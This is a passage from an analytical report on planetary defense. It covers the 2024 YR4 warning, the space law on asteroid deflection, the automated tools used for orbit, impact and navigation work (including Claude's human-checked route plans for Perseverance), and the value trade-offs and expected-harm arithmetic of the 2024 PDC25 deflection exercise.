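Less than a year later, the warning system had its first real case, asteroid 2024 YR4. Borzych (2025) reconstructed the response for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, using 36 interviews and about 900 emails. The probabilities below are for an impact on Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Impact probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
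| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid, and the first estimates followed soon after |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | The estimate kept rising as new observations came in |
| 27 January | Just over 1% | Three monitoring centres agreed that it had crossed the warning threshold |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA notified the White House science office, FEMA, the Space Force and the State Department |
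| 29 January | 1.3% | NASA notified a wider group of agencies; IAWN notified SMPAG and the UN office |
| 30 January | No new figure | The UN office notified member states |
| 5 February | Below 2% | SMPAG decided that it was too early to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaked |
| 20 February | Below 1% | New observations moved the likely path away from Earth |
| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA and IAWN told the same groups that the danger had passed |

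IAWN had never before issued such a warning outside an exercise. The rule worked much as its designers had intended. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) stresses that once an object meets the numerical criteria, the decision to notify does not depend on how alarming any one agency finds it.

People still had to decide when an asteroid had met the criteria. The three centres, which belong to NASA, ESA and an Italian group called NEODyS, use separate methods. Shortly before the asteroid crossed the threshold, their estimates were 0.5%, 0.99% and 0.89%. At the peak they were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Such differences can matter near any fixed limit. In December, the centres' estimates were within 20% of one another, but two centres placed the asteroid at level 1 on the Torino Scale, a public hazard rating from 0 to 10, while NASA's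 placed it at level 0. Analysts compared their data and their reasons for trusting particular observations, but each centre kept its own method. Directive 8740.1 also gives NASA's planetary defense office broad discretion over when to send its notifications.

The first weeks depended on very few people. Wildfires forced most of the analysts at NASA's centre to evacuate in January, and Davide Farnocchia continued the calculations from his home in Idaho. By mid-January he had calculated a 70% chance that the estimate would rise above 1%, which gave officials two weeks to prepare. A new administration took office on 20 January, and NASA had to find out whom to notify in several agencies just as the estimate approached the threshold.

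The notice gave the asteroid's diameter as 40 to 90 metres and listed a broad band of regions that an impact could affect, from the eastern Pacific across South America, the Atlantic and Africa to the Arabian Sea and South Asia. NASA declined to publish a more precise corridor, because a map of possible impact points leaves out the much larger region of space through which the asteroid could pass harmlessly. An amateur put a fairly accurate corridor online anyway. A newspaper then redrew it through several countries that the original did not cross, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

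SMPAG did not follow its own threshold for planning missions. The possible impact was less than eight years away and its probability was above 1%. The asteroid's estimated size range began below 50 metres, but its absolute magnitude of about 23.9 easily met the brightness criterion. On 5 February, the group decided to wait until around the end of April, when telescopes would be losing sight of the asteroid. Borzych explains that the thresholds are non-binding guidance. NASA did not start a reconnaissance mission either, although the threat met the American benchmark for considering one.

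Waiting was reasonable because it would take up about three months out of nearly eight years, and further observations were likely to rule out an impact, as they did within three weeks. Borzych recommends changing future exercises to match, because participants have traditionally started planning missions at level 1 on the Torino Scale, which proved premature in practice.

The decision would have looked different if the asteroid had faded from view with a 10% chance of impact. Astronomers expected no further observations until 2028, only four years before the possible impact. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer who studied possible missions, found that a reconnaissance spacecraft could in theory have launched in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027, but he added that nobody can currently prepare such a mission that quickly. In such a case, three months could matter a great deal, and the thresholds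 don't specify when it is safe to wait.

The estimate for this asteroid, the first to set off an international warning, never reached 10%, so neither the threshold for preparedness planning nor the American benchmark for prevention applied. Even if the estimate had gone higher, the United States would probably have had no prevention benchmark for this threat. The country was not among the regions in the notice, and the asteroid was far smaller than the 300 metres at which the NSTC expected an impact anywhere to meet its tests.

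The thresholds also apply only to Earth. The possible Moon impact in 2032 could have endangered satellites and astronauts, but neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defense office had instructions to monitor threats to the Moon. The Webb telescope's observations have since ruled out that impact, and NASA (2026) expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 kilometres above the lunar surface. *JWST Observations* gives a consistent distance of 22,900 kilometres, plus or minus 800, from the Moon's centre.

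### What the law allows

No treaty deals specifically with asteroid deflection. Lawyers have to apply general space law, most of which dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when its drafters were thinking about satellites and nuclear weapons.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, all states are free to explore and use outer space. On the usual reading, a government can therefore send a kinetic impactor to an asteroid without other countries' permission. It must have due regard for their interests, and it must consult them beforehand if it has reason to believe the mission could interfere harmfully with their activities in space, though this does not give them a veto.

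The treaty also makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. A government that let an AI system choose or carry out a deflection would still be responsible for it under the same rule.

Nuclear devices face much stricter limits. The Outer Space Treaty prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way. Lawyers can argue about whether this covers a device that flies straight to an asteroid, and whether such a device is a weapon at all. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is clearer, because it bans nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in outer space, even for peaceful purposes.

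That 1963 treaty binds the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom. A majority of its parties, including all three, must approve any amendment. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. China and France never joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force.

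A government might also plead necessity, which in international law can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. Engineers may need to launch a deflection mission many years before the impact, when opponents could deny that the danger is imminent. The limit on harm to others would make it especially hard to defend a nuclear deflection that protected one region by increasing the risk to another.

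The rules on compensation come mainly from the Liability Convention of 1972. A state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on Earth's surface, even if the state was not at fault. If a rocket carrying an impactor failed and fell on a town, the launching state would be liable. A partial precedent is the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars to settle Canada's claim.

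A failed deflection that moves the impact to another country is harder to judge. The asteroid is not a space object under the convention, because nobody launched it. The injured country would argue that the spacecraft caused the damage by moving the asteroid. The launching state could reply that the asteroid caused the damage and was going to hit Earth anyway. No court or claims commission has ruled on such a case.

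This uncertainty gives governments a reason to hold back. No treaty clearly obliges a state to deflect an asteroid, so a state that does nothing faces little legal risk, while one that tries and fails could face enormous claims. Countries that launch a space object together are jointly liable, and a victim may claim the full amount from any one of them. Governments could agree in advance to waive such claims, but they would have to negotiate this with every country in the risk corridor, and perhaps with countries just beyond it.

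The UN Security Council could in principle resolve some of these problems. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can make decisions that bind all member states, and under the UN Charter those obligations prevail over other treaties. It might therefore authorise a nuclear deflection that the 1963 treaty would otherwise prohibit. Whether an asteroid counts as a threat to peace is unsettled, but in 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, so the threat does not have to be military.

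The warning procedure does not send a case to the Security Council automatically, so a member state or the Secretary-General would have to raise it there. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto a decision, and all five have nuclear weapons. If the Council could not agree, a government might still launch a mission on its own and defend the decision afterwards. SMPAG's legal working group published an overview of the law in 2020, but the report on the 2024 exercise still listed legal questions among the gaps and recommended a separate workshop on them.

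## What is already left to machines?

Software already does most of the arithmetic of planetary defense and much of the sorting. In 2022 it also steered the DART spacecraft for its last four hours. How much confidence each system deserves depends on how people can check its results.

### Calculating orbits and damage

Sentry-II updates its long-range forecasts automatically as observatories send in measurements. Scout, its companion at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, handles newly spotted objects. According to the National Science and Technology Council, Scout monitors the listings of the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearinghouse for asteroid observations, and computes where a possible asteroid could go before anyone has confirmed the discovery. ESA's Meerkat does the same job.

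A new object's orbit can be hard to determine because there may be only three or four observations, all from one night. An orbit has six unknowns. These observations supply four of them, two for the object's position on the sky and two for its apparent motion. They contain almost no information about the other two, its distance and how fast it is approaching or receding.

Meerkat therefore tries a large number of combinations, as Drury, Gianotto and colleagues (2026), in *The ESA Meerkat Asteroid Guard*, explain. It lays out a grid of 160 distances by 160 speeds, finds the orbit that best fits the observations at each point, and follows that orbit for 30 days to see whether it hits Earth. Each point gets a weight,

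w = exp(−Q/2) × ρ^(2 − 5η),

where Q is the sum of squared residuals from the fit, ρ is the distance, and η describes how steeply asteroid numbers rise towards smaller sizes. The impact score is the total weight of the points that hit Earth divided by the total weight of all points.

With the value Meerkat uses, η = 0.41, the exponent of ρ is −0.05, so distance barely affects the weight. There is more room for asteroids farther away, but a distant object must be larger to look equally bright, and larger objects are rarer, so the two effects almost cancel out. Drury and colleagues note that this assumption about the asteroid population significantly affects the results. The calculation is therefore automatic but still includes a human judgement.

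If the score is high enough, Meerkat emails its subscribers the likely impact times and places, and astronomers can turn their telescopes to the object. Scout, Italy's NEOScan and an internal monitor at the Minor Planet Center run alongside Meerkat.

These monitors have an unusually good test record because their predictions can be checked within days. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (Chow, Jurić and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven asteroids that astronomers found less than a day before they hit Earth. Meerkat started work in 2021 and contributed to the alerts for all seven that arrived after that. But the largest of the eleven was only about 5 or 6 metres across, and most of Sentry-II's century-long forecasts cannot be checked yet.

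For larger and more distant threats, astronomers rely on independent calculations by NASA, ESA and NEODyS, as they did before the warning about 2024 YR4. Comparing the results would probably reveal a programming error at one centre, but it might not reveal an error in the observations, because all three centres use largely the same measurements.

Another program estimates what an impact would do. NASA's Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk model, or PAIR, is a Monte Carlo simulation, meaning that it draws the unknown quantities at random many times over and looks at the spread of outcomes. Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson, in *A Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk Model*, developed the original version. Later descriptions by Wheeler (2024) and NASA (2026) give these steps:

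1. Draw an asteroid's size, density and other properties from ranges that fit the observations so far and what scientists know about asteroids in general.
2. Take a possible entry point, speed and angle from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's orbit calculations.
3. Simulate the asteroid's passage through the atmosphere, including where it breaks up.
4. Work out how far the blast, the heat and any tsunami would reach, and whether there would be global effects.
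5. Count the people inside the damaged area, using a population map.
6. Repeat this for millions of cases, and compute how likely each level of damage is.

PAIR also varies the settings of its damage formulas, since scientists are unsure of those too. The formulas have to be simple enough to run millions of times.

An average from such a model can mislead. Suppose that out of 1,000 simulated impacts, 900 harm nobody, 90 affect 10,000 people each and 10 affect 5 million each. The average is about 51,000 people, although no single case comes close to that. Almost all of the average comes from the worst 1% of cases. PAIR can produce the whole distribution, but officials have to decide how much weight to give that 1%.

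### Sorting candidates

Monitors such as Meerkat work from the Minor Planet Center's list of unconfirmed candidates, and other software largely determines which objects get onto that list. Some of that software uses trained classifiers. At the Zwicky Transient Facility in California, for example, neural networks pick out the streaks that fast-moving asteroids leave in images and reject most image flaws and satellite trails. People then check the remaining detections.

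The next filter, a program called digest2, gives each new object a score from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles a near-Earth object. The Minor Planet Center normally lists those that score 65 or more, after its staff review them. This has worked for over a decade, but the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will strain the system. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (Singh, Jurić and Ivezić, 2026) cites an estimate that Rubin alone could add about 129 candidates a night under the present rule, compared with a current total of 5 to 27. Only about 11 of them (8.3%) would be near-Earth objects, and other telescopes would waste most of their follow-up time on the rest.

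Singh and colleagues propose a replacement, pneo, which calculates a true probability. Like Meerkat, it goes through the possible distances and speeds. For each one, it looks up how many near-Earth objects and how many other bodies a model of the Solar System predicts on such an orbit. It adds these up and computes

P(NEO) = Λ(NEO) / [Λ(NEO) + Λ(other)],

where Λ is the expected number of objects of each type that would look like the one observed.

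The sum has to account for the wider range of positions and velocities an object could have at larger distances. At twice the distance, the same patch of sky covers four times the area, and the same range of apparent motion covers four times the range of sideways velocities. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the range of possible combinations by 16. Because digest2 leaves this factor out, it often misclassifies slow, distant bodies as near-Earth objects.

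On simulated Rubin data, 96% of the objects pneo selected were near-Earth objects, compared with 48% for digest2, when both caught the same fraction of the near-Earth objects present. The gain was smaller on real data. Pneo's percentage was 1.4 to 1.7 times as high as digest2's on Rubin observations, and only 1.14 times as high on candidates from the existing list.

An early version also failed on 11 of 499 real candidates. Its population model stopped at a certain faintness, and these candidates lay entirely beyond that limit, so the formula came out as zero divided by zero. All 11 were near-Earth objects, the kind of object the program exists to find. Singh and colleagues fixed the fault by extending the model to fainter objects.

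When software sorts objects, it makes minor decisions about them. An object that scores too low may get no follow-up, and nobody has to approve that outcome. A mistake is usually recoverable, because a survey may well pick up the same asteroid again later.

### Recommending a method

In *The Deflector Selector*, Nesvold, Greenberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model to recommend how to deflect a given asteroid by predicting which of three methods would work: a nuclear explosive device, a kinetic impactor or a gravity tractor.

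No real deflections existed to learn from, so the researchers simulated some. They invented asteroids between 50 metres and a kilometre wide, placed each one at Earth at the moment of impact, and ran its orbit backwards for 15 years. From this they worked out when a telescope would first have seen it, how soon a rocket could have reached it, and how heavy a spacecraft the rocket could have carried. They then ran the orbit forwards, applied the strongest push each method could deliver, and checked whether the asteroid still hit.

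Inside Science's *Stopping Armageddon With Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that researchers simulated more than 18 million deflection attempts, trained a model on some of the results, and tested it on the rest. The model matched the simulation in more than 90% of the test cases and took minutes, while the simulation took days. In about a quarter of the scenarios, none of the three deflection methods would have worked.

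The 90% figure measures how closely the model matches the simulation, so any mistake in the simulation's assumptions carries over to the model. Nesvold and colleagues gave every asteroid a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre, about twice the latest estimate for Dimorphos. They drew the momentum enhancement factor evenly from 0 to 4, since nobody had yet measured it in space. They also assumed that astronomers would know the orbit as soon as they saw the asteroid, and that a rocket would leave immediately.

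These simplifications matter less for the program's purpose, which was to guide research funding. Governments cannot afford to develop every deflection method, so Nesvold and colleagues wanted to know which ones would help against the widest range of asteroids. A model can be useful for that even if it is wrong about many individual objects. The program is much less suited to choosing a mission for a particular asteroid. It also always pushed the asteroid along its direction of travel, so it did not choose which way to move the impact point.

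Specialists still compare possible asteroid missions for the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). In a 2025 exercise with a hypothetical asteroid, a NASA-led team compared reconnaissance, deflection and disruption missions and gave SMPAG its results, according to *NASA Analysis of Space Mission Options for the 2025 Planetary Defense Conference*.

### Steering DART

The strongest example of a machine carrying out a deflection is SMART Nav, the software that guided DART into Dimorphos. In the final month before impact, navigators on the ground used pictures from the spacecraft's camera to refine its course, and SMART Nav took control for the last four hours and five minutes (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023, *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense*).

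At that point it could see only Didymos, so it steered towards the larger asteroid. It detected Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact and turned towards it with 50 minutes left. It stopped manoeuvring two and a half minutes before impact, so that the spacecraft would stop shaking and its last pictures would be sharp.

Controllers could not have guided DART's final approach to Dimorphos by remote control. Rehm explains in *SMART Nav* that about a minute and a half would pass between sending a command and seeing its effect. DART travelled some 550 kilometres in that time. Its thrusters were also weak, accelerating it at about a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. Ten minutes of continuous thrust would have moved it sideways by less than 200 metres, not much more than the width of Dimorphos, so a late correction could easily have been too small.

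About once a second, SMART Nav found the bright blobs in the latest image, located the centre of each and picked the smaller one as its target. It then predicted where Dimorphos would be relative to the spacecraft's course and calculated whether firing the thrusters was worth the fuel. Engineers wrote these procedures by hand, and they ran on a processor about as powerful as a 1990s PlayStation. SMART Nav was therefore fixed automated software, although it responded to the images much more flexibly than most spacecraft programs respond to their inputs.

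The engineers had to test DART's navigation software against an asteroid nobody had seen up close. Rehm reports that they ran between 10,000 and 20,000 simulations of the final approach. They varied the asteroids' brightness and tried shapes such as potatoes, dog bones and a rubber duck. Early versions often missed. In some runs, a shadow across Didymos made it look like two objects, and the software chose the wrong target. The team also had to prepare for the possibility of an undiscovered third asteroid in the system.

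They then tested parts of the system in flight. DART's camera watched Jupiter's moon Europa emerge from behind the planet, much as Dimorphos would later emerge from behind Didymos. Chen, Jensenius and Ericksen (2023), in *NASA's DART SMART Nav*, describe how the team updated and reran the simulation after each flight test, then adjusted the software where necessary. People could have retaken control until about half an hour before impact.

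SMART Nav identified Dimorphos in the images and chose when to fire the thrusters. People had already chosen the target, the launch date and the approach path, and the approach path largely determined which way the impact would push the asteroid. A mistake in the last four hours could have wasted the mission but not sent Dimorphos towards Earth.

### Destroying a stray rocket

Rocket launches offer a closer parallel to a machine making an irreversible decision. If a rocket strays towards a populated area, someone or something has to destroy it. On American launches, a safety officer traditionally watched the tracking data and could send a destruct command by radio. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew with an onboard system in charge of that decision in February 2017, and such autonomous flight termination systems are now common.

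The onboard computer continually compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers and safety officials set before launch. If the rocket breaks one of those limits, for example because its debris could land outside the permitted area, the computer destroys the rocket. Nobody has to approve the decision, and there may be only seconds to act.

A correct automated decision can still be carried out too slowly. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the automated safety system correctly detected that the rocket was off course and set off its explosives. But the charges were too weak to destroy the rocket quickly, and it kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up.

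This is delegation at the third and fourth levels, deciding and carrying out. People accept it because destroying an uncrewed rocket that may be heading for a town is nearly always safer than letting it continue, so officials can write the rule in advance and set its limits cautiously. Asteroid deflection has no such safe default, since doing nothing may allow an impact and a poorly aimed push may move the impact to another country.

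### General models in space operations

Unlike the systems described so far, general AI models can take on new kinds of tasks, and they have begun to do some work in space operations. The clearest case is from Mars, where NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports the drives and notes that human drivers had planned such routes for 28 years.

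Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out waypoints for the rover to follow. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the developer's own account, adds that engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the route in ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

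Engineers checked the result by running the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, which tracked more than 500,000 variables, and by reviewing the route themselves. They made only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. According to Anthropic, the engineers expect the method to halve planning time.

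In terms of delegation levels, Claude recommended a route and people accepted it. Two drives are a small sample, but the arrangement is sensible. The engineers had an accurate model of the rover, long experience of judging routes, and time to examine the plan before sending it. People planning an asteroid deflection would also have time, but their model of the asteroid would be much less accurate, and nobody has ever chosen a deflection for a real threat.

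Other work is at an earlier stage. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on space mission planning, mentions language models that monitor spacecraft data, explain faults and carry out commands once a person has confirmed them. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) describes an experiment in which three general models made decisions for simulated spacecraft in trouble. Each model faced each situation several times, for a total of 180 calls. At the lowest randomness setting, 98.9% of the answers matched the model's most common answer to the same question, and 95.6% did at a higher randomness setting. Agreement dropped most where the right choice was ambiguous. These figures measure consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

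Proposals to use AI in planetary defense itself remain general. In *Space AI*, a survey of the field, Wang (2025) lists tracking near-Earth objects and supporting decisions in uncertain environments among the uses of AI in deep space. Wang does not suggest that a model should choose a deflection, and lists the ethics of delegating high-stakes decisions to machines as an open problem.

### The choice that people have kept

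No machine now chooses whether to deflect an asteroid. NASA noted after the 2024 exercise that this choice belongs to governments. Machines that act alone have a narrow task and a goal that people set in advance, such as hitting the smaller of two asteroids or destroying a rocket if it crosses a set boundary. Engineers could test these systems on thousands of simulated cases, and a person had authorised each mission. Claude is an exception because it isn't limited to a narrow task, so engineers checked its plan line by line before the rover moved.

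Machines controlled DART's last hours and the destruction of stray rockets mainly because people could not have reacted in time. Speed is a much weaker reason to let an AI system choose a deflection, since that choice usually allows months or years of deliberation. Anyone who wants to hand it over would have to argue that the system would choose better than people.

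## How much of the decision is calculation and how much is values?

Anyone who argues that an AI system would make better deflection choices than people has to say what "better" means. Space agencies faced this problem in an exercise for the 2025 Planetary Defense Conference, a meeting of asteroid specialists in South Africa. The organisers invented an asteroid, 2024 PDC25, and SMPAG, the space agencies' planning group, treated it as a real threat. After months of calculation, the group recommended that someone decide which way to push the asteroid and how, but it did not recommend a direction or a method itself.

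### An impact in central Africa

In the scenario, astronomers have known since 2025 that the asteroid will hit Earth, and in April 2028 a reconnaissance spacecraft flies past it to narrow down where. IAWN's mock warning after the flyby, *Updated potential for impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25*, predicts an impact on 24 April 2041 somewhere along a 470-kilometre strip across Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The asteroid is 140 to 160 metres wide. In *Impact Risk Assessment*, Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2025) estimate that the blast would affect about 490,000 people on average, and more than a million in about 1% of cases.

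A deflection would move the impact point along a line running roughly north to south. To the north, the point would cross central Africa, the Mediterranean and eastern Europe, passing near Athens, Bucharest, Minsk and St Petersburg before it left Earth. To the south, it would cross southern Africa near Cape Town, then the South Atlantic and the edge of Antarctica. If the push were too weak to make the asteroid miss Earth, it would hit somewhere along the way.

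Governments would have to choose a direction and a method. If they chose south, they would also have to choose between a total deflection, which makes the asteroid miss Earth, and a partial one, which drops it in the Southern Ocean. The table combines mission studies from *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios* (Cano, Barbee and colleagues, 2025) and *Ion-Beam Deflection Missions for the 2024 PDC25 Scenario* (Chodas, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) with population figures from NASA's *Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Exercise* (2025).

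| | North, total | South, total | South, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 7,370 km | 15,352 km | 5,046 km |
| People along the corridor | 80–120 million | 15–25 million | About the same as for south, total |
| Kinetic impactors | Cannot do it | 4–7 | Can only help |
| Ion beam spacecraft | 2–3 | 4–5 | 2 |
| Spacecraft carrying nuclear devices | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two total displacements add up to far more than Earth's diameter because they allow for the pull of Earth's gravity.

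Kinetic impactors can't push this asteroid north because an impactor pushes roughly in the direction it is travelling when it hits, and all the available routes would push the asteroid south. An ion beam or a nuclear device can push either way. The impactors would also need a separate spacecraft beside the asteroid to measure its mass and check the effect of each strike.

A partial deflection needs the smallest push but the most accuracy, and no mission has tried to place an asteroid's impact point so precisely. NASA simulated the largest version of the asteroid hitting the open Southern Ocean and found that the waves would be too small to cause substantial damage. The effect of a hit closer to Antarctica's ice sheets is uncertain.

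SMPAG's decision charts, which ESA has published, give the timetable if governments choose in April 2028.

| Method | Primary launch | Backup launch | Spare time before the primary launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion beam | October 2029 | April 2030 | None |
| Kinetic impactors | July 2030 | May 2034 | 3 months |
| Nuclear devices | April 2031 | April 2033 | None |

If governments waited beyond April 2028, they would miss the primary launches for the ion beam and nuclear missions, though they could wait until July for the impactors. Chodas and colleagues looked only at ion beam launches up to April 2030, because later ones would be about 40% less effective and need nearly twice as many spacecraft. Only nuclear devices could go ahead before anyone had chosen between north and south, so a long argument over that choice could leave them as the only option.

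### North or south?

The shorter distance favours north, and the smaller population favours south. A simple calculation puts the two on one scale. Suppose that a failed deflection always leaves the impact somewhere in the chosen corridor, and that an impact in the northern corridor harms six times as many people, since the charts put its population at about six times the southern one's. If a northward mission succeeds with probability n and a southward mission with probability s, north does less expected harm only when

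6 × (1 − n) < 1 − s.

If south succeeds 90% of the time, north has to succeed more than 98.3% of the time.

The factor of six is crude because it compares the corridors' total populations, and the asteroid would hit only one place. The northern corridor is also shorter, so its people live closer together. If it were half as long on the ground as the southern one, an average stretch would have twelve times as many people as an equal stretch in the south, and the northern option would have to succeed 99.2% of the time.

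A northward mission needs a lower success rate if some failures leave the asteroid on its original course. A rocket that explodes on the launch pad does this, whichever direction people had chosen. Suppose half of all failures are like this, and an impact at the original site does as much harm as one in the northern corridor. The average failure of a southward mission then does 3.5 units of harm instead of 1, and a northward mission needs a success rate of only 94.2%.

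These are disagreements about facts, and better models of launch failures and population could narrow them. Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. For the heaviest version of the asteroid and an ion beam launch in October 2029, Chodas and colleagues find that two spacecraft could push it north, while pushing it south would take four. Suppose each spacecraft has a 90% chance of working, failures are independent, and nobody sends spares. The push north then has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of success, and the push south has a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance. Multiplying each chance of failure by the harm that failure would cause gives 1.14 units for north and 0.34 for south.

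South therefore has less than a third of the expected harm, but it is almost twice as likely to end with an asteroid hitting Earth. The choice depends on whether someone would rather minimize expected casualties, which favors south, or maximize the chance of no impact at all, which favors north. Two people could do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree. Spare spacecraft would narrow the gap between the two options, but would cost more.

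The organisers put much the same choice to the conference audience. In NASA's slides, decision makers can give priority to exposing fewer people, to moving the asteroid a shorter distance so that the mission is more likely to work, or to using a method already tested in flight. Exposing fewer people favours pushing the asteroid south, while moving it a shorter distance favours pushing it north. Choosing a tested method means using kinetic impactors, which can only push it south.

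### Judgements inside the numbers

Most inputs to the choice combine something that experts can measure or model with something that people have to judge.

| Input | Matter of fact | Matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | How many people live in each damage zone | How injuries and lost homes compare with deaths |
| Certainty | How likely each mission is to work | How many expected casualties a better chance of no impact is worth |
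| New exposure | Who would be in danger if the push fell short | Whether endangering people who were safe is worse than leaving others in danger |
| Countries | Which countries lie under each corridor | Whether one country may shift risk onto another, and on what terms |
| Nuclear use | How far a device would move the asteroid | Whether a more reliable push justifies a nuclear explosion in space |

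Even the estimate of 490,000 people affected depends on a judgement about how to weight different levels of damage. NASA's damage model, PAIR, counts everyone in the zone where no one could survive, 60% of people where most houses would collapse, 30% where structural damage would be widespread, and 10% where windows would shatter. Ten thousand people in the area with shattered windows therefore count the same as a thousand in the zone where no one could survive. Wheeler and colleagues state these weights openly, and others could defend different ones. The model also uses 2020 population figures for an impact in 2041, although the Congo's population is growing fast. This is a factual weakness, which better population forecasts could reduce.

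Engineering limits can involve judgements too. To avoid breaking up the asteroid, Cano and colleagues generally kept the velocity change from each impactor below 10% of the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed at which loose rock would leave it permanently. In some cases they used 4%, to allow for uncertainty about the momentum enhancement factor. A stricter limit makes a break-up less likely, but each strike then deflects the asteroid less, so the mission may need more spacecraft. Physics can inform the limit, but planners must decide how much risk of a break-up to accept.

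The hardest judgement concerns people who were never in danger, because a deflection attempt that falls short can move the impact to them. The former astronaut Russell Schweickart, in *Decision Program on Asteroid Threat Mitigation* (2008), calls such risk shifting "an inseparable element" of deflection by any method. A strict rule against endangering anyone who was safe would therefore forbid deflection, and the people of Angola and the Congo would have to endure the impact or move. Most people would probably want a weaker rule, such as one requiring consent or compensation, but even compensation is contentious. In conference slides published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), the legal scholar Luciano Vaz Ferreira asks whether it is fair to make a state pay when its attempted rescue goes wrong.

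The countries that would bear the risk may have little say in the choice. Romania, Ukraine and Russia, all on or near the northern corridor, have agencies in SMPAG, but none of the group's twenty members was African when it met in October 2025. An American government that followed its own benchmarks would probably not have considered prevention, because those benchmarks count only harm to the United States. Moving the danger south may still be right on population grounds. But a panel without African members would be proposing to move it from eastern Europe towards Cape Town, and people there could reasonably ask who had set the weights.

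The next exercise, for a conference in May 2027, puts richer countries at risk. In another *Impact Risk Assessment*, Wheeler, Coates and colleagues describe an invented asteroid with a 19% chance of hitting Earth on 10 July 2038. Its risk corridor crosses the United States, Canada, France, Italy, Greece and Turkey. Some of the governments best able to launch a mission would then be choosing between protecting their own people and protecting their neighbours.

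The technical and political answers differ most clearly on nuclear use. Cano and colleagues assume one spacecraft carrying several 100-kiloton devices and setting them off one after another, and find that it could push even the heaviest version of the asteroid off Earth in either direction during its close passes of the Sun in 2032, 2034 or 2037. A program that ranked options only by the size of the push and the number of launches would pick it. SMPAG describes the option in its charts as politically and legally fraught. In the 2023 exercise, when nothing else seemed able to push the asteroid clear of Earth, SMPAG recommended developing nuclear devices. In October 2024, when other methods might work, it left them off the list of deflection missions to start designing. SMPAG seems to treat nuclear devices as a last resort, which is a defensible value judgment, but no formula in the mission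 studies includes it.

### Acting against waiting

Waiting can be very valuable when new information is expected, as two economics papers from 1974 explain. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knew how much people would later value it untouched. Development is permanent, but an untouched area can still be developed later. If people expect to learn more, leaving the area alone has an additional value, called option value, because it keeps both choices open. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages overlook this value and make irreversible choices too readily.

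An asteroid complicates the argument because waiting is also irreversible. Launch windows pass, and a later push has less time to change the asteroid's path. Suppose the asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting Earth, and governments will learn for certain whether it will hit if they wait. A mission now would have a 90% chance of success, and a later one would have a 70% chance. The mission costs C, and an impact would cause losses of L.

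- Acting now costs C for certain, plus a 10% × 10% chance of losing L. The expected cost is C + 0.01L.
- Waiting means paying for a mission only if the asteroid is going to hit. The expected cost is 0.1C + 0.03L.

Acting now is better when 0.02L is greater than 0.9C, so when L exceeds 45C. For an $800 million mission, that is $36 billion. More generally, if p is the impact probability and s₁ and s₂ are the chances of success now and later, acting now is better when

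L > C × (1 − p) / [p × (s₁ − s₂)].

The bar for acting early is lower when an impact is more likely or when waiting would reduce the chance of success more. If a later mission would work just as well, the bar is infinite, so there is no reason to hurry.

Filling in L requires a judgment about how much a life is worth. If each life counts as $10 million, 3,600 deaths are enough to reach $36 billion. Some cost-benefit analyses scale the value of a life to national income, which might give $100,000 in a very poor country. It would then take 360,000 deaths to justify the same mission, even though the asteroid, the rocket and the probabilities are identical.

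The example so far also assumes that a mission cannot make things worse. Let r be the chance that a push turns a miss into a hit when the asteroid would otherwise have passed safely. Acting now then adds an expected loss of 0.9rL. If r is 1%, the loss from an impact has to exceed about 82C, or $65 billion, for acting now to be better. If r is above 2.2%, acting now is never better, however large the loss, because the early push adds more risk of impact than it removes.

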